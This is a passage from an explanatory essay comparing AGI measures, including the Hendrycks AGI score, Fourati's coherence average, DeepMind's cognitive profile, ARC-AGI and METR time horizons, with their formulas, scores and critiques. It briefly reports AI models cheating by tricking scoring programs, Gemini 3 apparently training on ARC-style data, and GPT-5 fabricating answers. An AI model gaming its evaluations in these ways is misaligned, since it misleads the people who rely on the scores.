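| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name a color as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The list specifies tasks, which graders may check by hand or with the best tests available at the time. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes several tests that bear on GPT-5's score (Khoja is also one of the list's 33 authors). On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 got 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, it got 59.7%, up from 38.8% for the earlier GPT-4o but still below the human average. On IntPhys 2, which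 tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models at the time did only slightly better than guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, GPT-5 made something up more than 30% of the time, and it got none of the list's four points for avoiding such errors.

Specifying tasks rather than questions makes the score harder to game, because there is no fixed set of questions for a developer to train on. It also makes the score less reliable, because different graders could arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

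Some of the weights are odd. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and speed as a whole counts as much as mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable. Small changes to the weights don't affect the total much. Without the speed domain, GPT-5 would score 60%. Merging the storage and retrieval of long-term memories, which earlier versions of CHC theory treated as a single ability, would give it 61%.

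The 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is harder to interpret. Twelve of those points came from tasks involving images or sound, which GPT-4 could not process in these tests, and thirteen came from reasoning and mathematics. Long-term memory storage stayed at zero because neither model keeps learning after its training ends.

No official score exists for the models of 2026. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the score could not help settle the argument over GPT-6 Astra. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to fix most of the gaps, but thought memory storage needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

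A straight line through the two published scores would reach 95% in the autumn of 2028, close to Khoja's even-odds date. This gives the forecast little support, because a straight line fits any two scores, and the score for memory storage, which is worth ten points, had not changed at all.

### How much one strength can make up for another weakness

Adding up the domain scores lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 90 in five domains and 10 in the other five, and a second system scores 50 in all ten. Both have an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 50. The uneven system's geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of its ten scores, is 30. Its harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the scores' reciprocals, is 18. The even system's geometric and harmonic means are both 50.

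Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average overstates how general current models are. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but an engine with a broken fuel pump doesn't run at 90% of its power because the other nine parts work. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

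AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean. Lower values of *p* give low scores more weight, and as *p* approaches negative infinity only the lowest score counts. Fourati plots the result for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the area under the curve, divided by the width of that range, as the overall score. The uneven system in the example scores about 31.5.

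GPT-4's published score drops from 27% to 7% under this measure, and GPT-5's score drops from 58% (Fourati's starting figure, one point above the published total) to 24%. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is practically zero. For both models, most of the drop comes from the abilities scored at zero.

Those zeros also make the result fragile. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. Using one percentage point instead raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39% and its area score from 24% to about 36%. No memory test is precise enough to show which replacement value is right.

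The way one divides up the domains matters even more. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 instead of 0 on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its area score would rise from 24% to about 55%. GPT-5 itself gets an area score of about 54% if memory storage and retrieval count as one domain, as they did in earlier versions of the theory, because it no longer has a zero. Dividing the domains more finely has the opposite effect. Fourati calculates that GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19 if one takes a weighted geometric mean of the narrower abilities within reasoning, because the model scored zero on the card-sorting task.

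Fourati offers the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as outside support. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on them, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to the ordinary average of 58%. But the score depends on how hard the puzzles are, and an easy enough set would have produced a score of 58%.

The basic objection to averaging is still sound. A person who could form no new memories would struggle in almost any job, however good their mathematics, because so many other activities depend on memory. But some weaknesses matter much less. A profoundly deaf person would score at or near zero on auditory processing, so the harmonic mean would assign them almost no general intelligence, which is absurd. Neither the average nor Fourati's formula accounts for which abilities depend on which, so both score a lack of memory the same way as a lack of hearing.

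Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage, and recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total. Fourati also says no single number can capture general intelligence, and suggests using the area score alongside the ordinary average.

### DeepMind's profile

The framework Burnell and colleagues published for Google DeepMind in March 2026 lists ten faculties and gives no total score. It draws on cognitive science and neuroscience as well as on intelligence tests. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as knowing when one is unsure. Executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting wrong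 response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

The two lists overlap, but some systems would rank differently on each. Mathematics and speed make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score, while Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind treat neither as a faculty. They want evaluators to record speed on every task, but point out that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also treat attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across several domains.

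An evaluation under DeepMind's framework has three steps. First, the evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, an outside party should check them, and the evaluators should keep them private so that developers can't train on them. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators place the system on the range of human scores for each faculty. For example, a system might beat 80% of people at reasoning and 15% at learning. To combine the task scores within a faculty, the evaluators could take a simple average or use an item-response model, which estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

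This design is more careful than the AGI score's, but it is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with profiles of three hypothetical systems and no real ones. They say that there are large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many of the good tests are public.

To fill some of these gaps, Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle ran a contest in March and April 2026. Burnell and colleagues announced the contest, which offered $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. One winner in the executive functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple games that one of its makers describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a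 farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time, and it kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which others. A small model, Qwen3-30B, found a good matchup on its third turn but kept checking the alternatives. By the time it committed to a plan, around turn 13, the game had reversed the strengths. Because the games require little knowledge, a model that loses has probably planned badly or failed to change its plan.

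Turn Bench also shows how far the contest was from the full framework. The models were run through 100 scenarios of each of eight game variants, but only five people tried the games, and all five found them easy. Even if those five had been a random sample, their success would be compatible with over 40% of adults failing. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry in the same track, a planning test that compares a model's plan with an optimal one found by computer. The test needs no human grader, but only human scores on the same problems would show whether a plan 10% short of the optimum is better than most people's.

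The judging may have had problems too. The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from an online forum that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. That entry's test could still work even if the complaints are right, but finding out would require the independent checks and human trials that the framework calls for.

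### Which humans set the standard

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult", while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Suppose a system solves 15 out of 30 algebra problems, the median adult in Burnell's sample solves 12, and the median university graduate, representing the well-educated adult, solves 18. The system scores above one baseline and below the other. The gap between the baselines is probably widest for things people learn at school, and much smaller for recognizing faces or remembering yesterday's conversation.

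The "well-educated adult" is also a higher standard than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested abilities, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and which of two musical notes is higher. Many graduates would miss at least one of these. Since a typical graduate would not score 100%, GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it has 57% of a typical graduate's abilities. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier frameworks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Some of the tests have human averages, such as 88.9% on SPACE, but these don't show how one person would score on the whole list.

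DeepMind's population sample would solve that problem, but the framework sets a surprisingly high standard. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would fail that test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher, but if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would still be only about one in eleven. A system at the 50th percentile on every faculty therefore has much more even abilities than the median person.

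This standard is defensible because people with a weak memory or poor social skills can choose work that suits them and get help from others, while the developers of a general system want to give it any task a person could do. The standard then describes the range of human abilities rather than a typical human, so a system could fall short of it and still be more capable than most of the people in the sample.

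### Whether a test for people works on machines

People who pass a bar exam can usually do many other things too, because human abilities are correlated. Psychologists disagree about why. Spearman thought that all mental tests draw on one shared resource. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test used a different but overlapping mixture of many small processes. A more recent theory is that abilities help each other develop. A child with a good memory learns more words, which makes reading easier, and reading teaches more words. Fourati cites research finding that working memory and processing speed limit how well children reason.

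All three explanations depend on people having similar brains that develop in similar ways. Language models get their abilities differently. Developers can add image processing in one release and speech in the next, and they can leave out long-term learning altogether. That is how GPT-5 could get full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, a combination rarely found in healthy adults. An evaluator can't assume that a model that does well on the tested abilities will also do well on untested ones.

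Factor analysis has also revealed correlations among AI scores. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many abilities of AI systems rise together with the amount of computing used to train them. But this need not mean that models have anything like *g*. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, models with more training could be better at law, algebra and grammar simply because they were trained on more of each. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether the correlations are signs of general intelligence or of "achievement", meaning learned skill. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing would be a better test. If the models that were best at reasoning were also best at learning and memory, the case for a common ability would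 be stronger.

A test can also measure different abilities in a machine and a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, shows a grid of patterns with one missing and asks which pattern completes it. Psychologists use it to measure reasoning, since almost anyone who takes it can see the shapes clearly. In 2025 most people did better on it than AI models. But Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the same problems as written descriptions, enough to beat most people. They conclude that the models' main weakness was in seeing the patterns rather than in reasoning about them. This is probably right, though whoever writes the descriptions does some of the reasoning for the models by deciding which features of the shapes matter.

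The AGI score is less exposed to this problem than an ordinary IQ test because it tests narrow abilities separately. If an evaluator measures memory directly, it doesn't matter whether memory is correlated with vocabulary. That is a good reply as long as the list of abilities is complete. However, CHC theory came from studying how people differ, and factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Almost all adults know that a cup still exists when it is behind a book, so this knowledge doesn't appear as a factor in adult intelligence tests, but we can't assume that a machine has it. Hendrycks and colleagues add some tasks of this kind, including judging whether a video is physically plausible, but nobody knows how many others are missing.

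Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind call their list a starting point, acknowledging that some human faculties may turn out to be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have faculties people lack. They avoid some arguments by scoring what a system does, regardless of how. An assistant that writes notes after every conversation and rereads them the next day does well on their measure of memory if it remembers a user's preferences as well as a person would. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that relying on long inputs in place of lasting memory is inefficient and breaks down on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

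Brockman and his interviewer had the same disagreement over whether a model has to keep learning after training, but here an experiment can partly settle it. An evaluator could give the note-taking assistant a month of work and check whether it still applied a correction from the first week without a reminder. If it did, the objection that notes break down over long periods would be wrong for that task, whether or not notes count as a kind of memory.

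The larger gap in the evidence is whether the ability scores predict useful work. For people, psychologists have decades of data linking test scores to success at school and in jobs. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* points out that little such data exists for language models, and admits that good play in the Turn Bench games may not carry over to real tasks. It also raises the concern that a model's score depends on how well the prompt brings out its abilities. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say that researchers still have to demonstrate such links. Researchers could start by giving a few dozen models a planning test and then the same long projects. If the models that planned better on the test didn't finish more of the projects, the test would be a poor measure of planning in models, even if it worked well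 on people.

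## ARC-AGI: testing how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks

Any list of human abilities may leave something out. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid using a list by adding up a system's performance over every task a computer could pose. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are more practical and measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks.

### A sum over every computable environment

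Legg and Hutter's paper, *Universal Intelligence*, treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent acts again. Chess fits this pattern, and so does looking for food. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, meaning the rule it uses to pick its next action from everything that has happened so far, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit program gives a weight of about one thousandth, and a 20-bit program about one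 millionth. The weights shrink because the sum over infinitely many environments could otherwise be infinite. Giving simple environments more weight also rewards agents that try simple explanations first.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because confirming that a program is the shortest one for an environment means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell them apart. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure by sampling random programs and cutting off any that ran too long. The AGI Society lists a related proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which also generates interactive environments automatically and is meant to suit agents of any speed or level of intelligence.

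A second problem, which approximation doesn't solve, is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the chosen language the reference machine. Suppose one language describes a certain maze in 5 bits and a certain card game in 15, while another needs 15 bits for the maze and 5 for the card game. One agent is perfect at the maze and fails completely at the card game, and a second agent does the opposite. Counting only these two environments, the maze agent is 1,024 times as intelligent as the card player in the first language, and the card player is 1,024 times as intelligent as the maze agent in the second. A theorem limits how much program lengths can differ between two languages, because one can always add a program that translates between them. But the translator may be hundreds of bits long, and a ten-bit difference was enough to reverse the ranking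 in this example.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the disagreement can be arbitrarily large. Any agent that a computer could run will score as close to the maximum as one chooses on some reference machine. For example, suppose an agent always presses the left button. In a suitable language, a very short program describes a world where pressing anything else ends all reward forever. That world gets nearly all the weight, so the agent scores close to the maximum. Conversely, an agent designed to get the best possible score on one machine can get close to the worst on another.

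There is no accepted rule for which languages count as ordinary, so such languages can't simply be excluded as contrived, even if ordinary ones would mostly agree. The formula therefore depends on an unstated judgment about which environments matter, which a list of human abilities at least makes explicit.

### Skill that money can buy

Chollet makes the judgment openly too. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he limits the range of tasks to the sort people deal with. His main complaint is about measuring skill at all, because developers can buy as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. For a single task, the core of his formula is a ratio:

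generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the system must work out beyond what the practice examples show. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice. The full formula averages this ratio over many tasks and many ways of teaching each one. If one system masters a new card game in ten rounds and an otherwise identical system needs ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition, even though they now play equally well. A third system whose programmers built in the winning strategy would score low because its skill came from its priors.

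Chollet also defines these quantities by the lengths of programs, so his exact formula, like Legg and Hutter's, can't be computed. The ARC tests are a substitute for it. They are designed to keep the ratio's denominator about the same for all test-takers, so that differences in score reflect differences in efficiency.

### One puzzle, worked through

Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

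In a made-up example, the first pair shows a blue rectangular outline on a black background that is then filled with yellow. The rule might be "fill blue rectangles". In the second pair, a large outline is filled, but a small one with a cell missing from its edge stays empty. Now the rule could depend on the size or on the gap. In the third pair, a small unbroken outline is filled and a large broken one isn't, so size is irrelevant. The test grid contains an unbroken L-shape and a rectangle with a gap. Most people would fill the L and leave the rectangle empty.

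The examples alone don't settle this, because the rule "fill unbroken rectangles" also fits them and would leave the L empty. People prefer the broader rule because "inside a closed line" is a simple idea to them. Shared prior knowledge determines which explanations count as simple here, as the reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's formula.

Chollet takes the permitted knowledge from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on what infants understand, including that objects hold together and keep existing, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes have insides and outsides. The puzzles avoid words and cultural symbols, so solving them doesn't require knowing, for example, that green means "go". To limit how much prior experience helps, the designers make each puzzle different from the others and keep the ones used for official scores private.

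People have questioned from the start whether this works for machines. In early 2025, Hernández-Orallo told Science News (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*) that the puzzles may only test how well a model recognizes images, a doubt that also arises with Raven's matrices. The Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht was blunter: "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird."

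The best evidence on the other side is how scores on the first version changed between 2019 and 2024. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the launch report for the third version, recounts that language models improved on most tests over those years just by getting bigger, but stayed poor at ARC. Scores jumped only when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. A test that detects a real change in how models work measures more than weirdness. But OpenAI's o3 made its jump at great expense, which is at odds with doing well on a test of efficiency. Science News gives Chollet's figures of about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

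ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. An average puzzle took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version. Chollet and colleagues reported in their May 2025 paper, *ARC-AGI-2*, that o3 scored 3%. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5%.

Some of that rise probably came from practice. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. ARC's designers found a sign that Google's Gemini 3 had trained on ARC data. They gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colors, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses for those numbers. In Chollet's terms, the amount of experience was now large and unknown, so nobody could calculate the ratio.

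Small specialized systems also show that a high ARC score is evidence of generality only if the system wasn't specially prepared for ARC. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch. Nobody would call that model a general intelligence. The top entry in the 2026 competition, which can run without an internet connection, scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

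### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The game doesn't explain what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to find out that it is in a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A model gets only a short prompt telling it to win and to reply with an action.

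The puzzles included all the relevant examples, but in the games the player has to gather evidence by trying things, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal, and then plan. Later levels require combining what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also required that random button-pressing beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they allowed lucky wins on the easy first levels.

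ARC Prize set the human standard at a testing center in San Francisco, where members of the public earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game met this standard, not that a typical person solves all of them. If exactly two of the ten people had solved each game, the average player would have solved a fifth of the games they tried. The real share was higher, because six or more people solved many of the games.

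The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took. For each level it is

S = (h / a)²

where *a* is the system's number of actions and *h* is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. A limit on the ratio stops one lucky shortcut from dominating, and a level the system doesn't finish scores zero. Squaring makes waste expensive. A system that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

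Suppose a system matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or about 47%. A system that finished every level but took about 46% more actions than people on each would also score about 47%, so the total doesn't show whether a system is somewhat inefficient throughout or unable to finish the last level.

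Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can run for any length of time between moves, at any cost, without lowering its score. The designers acknowledge that reducing time, computing and data to a single count of actions is an opinionated choice. Its main advantage is that moves can be counted in the same way for people and machines.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

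At the start of September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with the adapter.

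Astra also beat people on efficiency, which the test was designed to measure. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected action counts to keep separating people from machines, because it thought an AI that could solve a game would still need to explore much more than a person. Leading models tend either to misunderstand how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

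Astra needed less experience than people but cost about 26 times as much per game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while the human players cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

Fewer actions don't necessarily mean better reasoning, either. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that action counts describe behavior without showing whether people and models formed the same ideas, or whether a model would change its reasoning if the task changed. One could test the latter by letting a model master a game and then changing one rule without telling it. A model that understood the game should notice and adjust.

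Astra's notes suggest that it formed something like a theory of each game. It invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is, which these games can't show.

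### Whether to test the model or the whole system

Comparing 62.7% with 99.9% understates the adapter's effect, because the two scores come from different reasoning settings. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score without the adapter. The amount of information the model retained therefore affected its score more than the amount of reasoning it did.

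OpenAI had raised the issue in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated what the model could do. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) ("Two changes by OpenAI raise GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by 188%"), explains the two faults OpenAI found. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see what it had done but not why. It also dropped the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both faults, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. These scores appear to come from the public games, which are easier, so they don't show that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2%.

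The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position. The people in San Francisco had no notepad, but they remembered from one move to the next what they were trying to do. On the standard harness, a model has a notepad but loses any reasoning it didn't write down. If the aim is to compare people with machines under similar conditions, the adapter comes closer. Burnell and colleagues add a practical argument for testing whole systems: companies often don't disclose how their products work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and customers use the whole product.

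ARC Prize defends the standard harness as an equal test for every company's models, and it believes a future AGI should be able to win with nothing more than its own notes. Another worry is that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. Burnell and colleagues concede that crediting a model with the abilities of its harness is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Before launch, ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The Duke team had designed its harness around a few public games, and the benefit didn't carry over to every new one. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues later got about 99% on the public games with unmodified Claude models. They supplied the method through their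 harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened, and plan inside it.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, states one verdict in the title. It is too strong. Retaining reasoning and condensing the history took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, even on the easier games, so those settings can't account for Astra's 99.9% on their own. Wu is closer in saying that both of Astra's scores are real, with 62.7% nearer to the ability of the model and 99.9% to that of the whole system. The choice between them can even change which model comes first:

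| Model | Standard harness | Highest score ARC Prize lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

In Faisal's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 is eleven points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but behind it in the right-hand column.

Chollet's answer to OpenAI in July suggests that it is better to separate benchmark-specific aids from general-purpose ones than to separate the model from the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if the settings and costs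 are clear. The distinction between aids follows from his definition of intelligence. Knowledge of ARC counts as prior knowledge whether it is in the harness or the model, while a general-purpose memory is part of the system being tested, so by that rule the 99.9% is a fair score.

The rule is much harder to enforce inside the model. Anyone can check an open harness for hints about the games, but outsiders can't read Astra's training data to see how many similar games it had practiced on. ARC Prize designed its private games to differ from the public ones, which limits the value of such practice, but a model could still have trained on many other kinds of games. This gap in the evidence affects both of Astra's scores and matters more than the argument over the adapter.

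### A test made from what AI finds hard

The designers of the ARC tests look for tasks that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as hard for AI systems "yet easy for humans". When AI systems catch up, the designers make a new version from tasks the systems still do poorly on, so critics can fairly say that the target is deliberately changed.

Suppose people have 1,000 abilities and the best AI has 950 of them. It scores zero on a test built from the other 50. A year later it has gained 40 of those, but it scores zero again on a new test built from the last ten. The launch scores are the same despite the AI's progress. The scores of under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 were therefore very weak evidence of how far AI was from AGI. They showed that the designers had found a gap, but how quickly AI closed it was more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models took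 about 14 months to go from 3% to over 90%, and on ARC-AGI-3 they went from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months.

ARC Prize doesn't deny any of this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". The definition of AGI behind the tests has not changed: a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra scored 99.9%, it called Astra meaningful progress without claiming that it was AGI. It points out that the games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, unlike the real world.

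This position is consistent, but it means that only the series as a whole, not any single ARC test, could show that AGI has arrived. When o3's score jumped in December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, the useful measure is how hard it is for the designers to make the next version. If a well-funded team searched for years and found no such tasks, that would be strong evidence, provided that they had searched widely, as with the "living benchmark". All three versions so far have used colored grids, and a failed search limited to those would leave most of what people do unexamined.

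Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to focus it on the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. That could break the series' rule that ordinary people can do the tasks. Most people can learn an unfamiliar game in ten minutes, but it is less clear that they can invent something during a test session. If they can't, a low score on the new test will no longer show that an AI lacks an ability ordinary people have.

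## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by how long tasks take people

ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with people by counting moves in games. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, uses tasks closer to paid work, mostly in software, and measures their difficulty by how long they take skilled people. It scores an AI system with a length of time, called the system's time horizon. METR predicts that a system with a time horizon of one hour will succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour.

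METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and the chart of them soon became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law and that it encouraged calls to slow AI development. Much of its appeal comes from the unit, since a day's work is familiar even to readers who don't know what a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 means.

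### From a stopwatch to a curve

For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds and the longest up to about 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a program can check.

To find out how long a task takes, METR pays people who know the field to do it as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long.

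Next, METR runs the AI system on every task several times, using a harness that gives it tools and sets limits on time and text. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as tricking the scoring program. METR then has a list of task lengths with a success rate beside each one, and fits a curve to it. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in a March 2026 analysis for METR:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

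Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task lowers the odds of success by the same proportion as going from ten hours to twenty. METR fits the curve by finding the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar ones, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

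The same curve gives the length at which a system should succeed four times out of five. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

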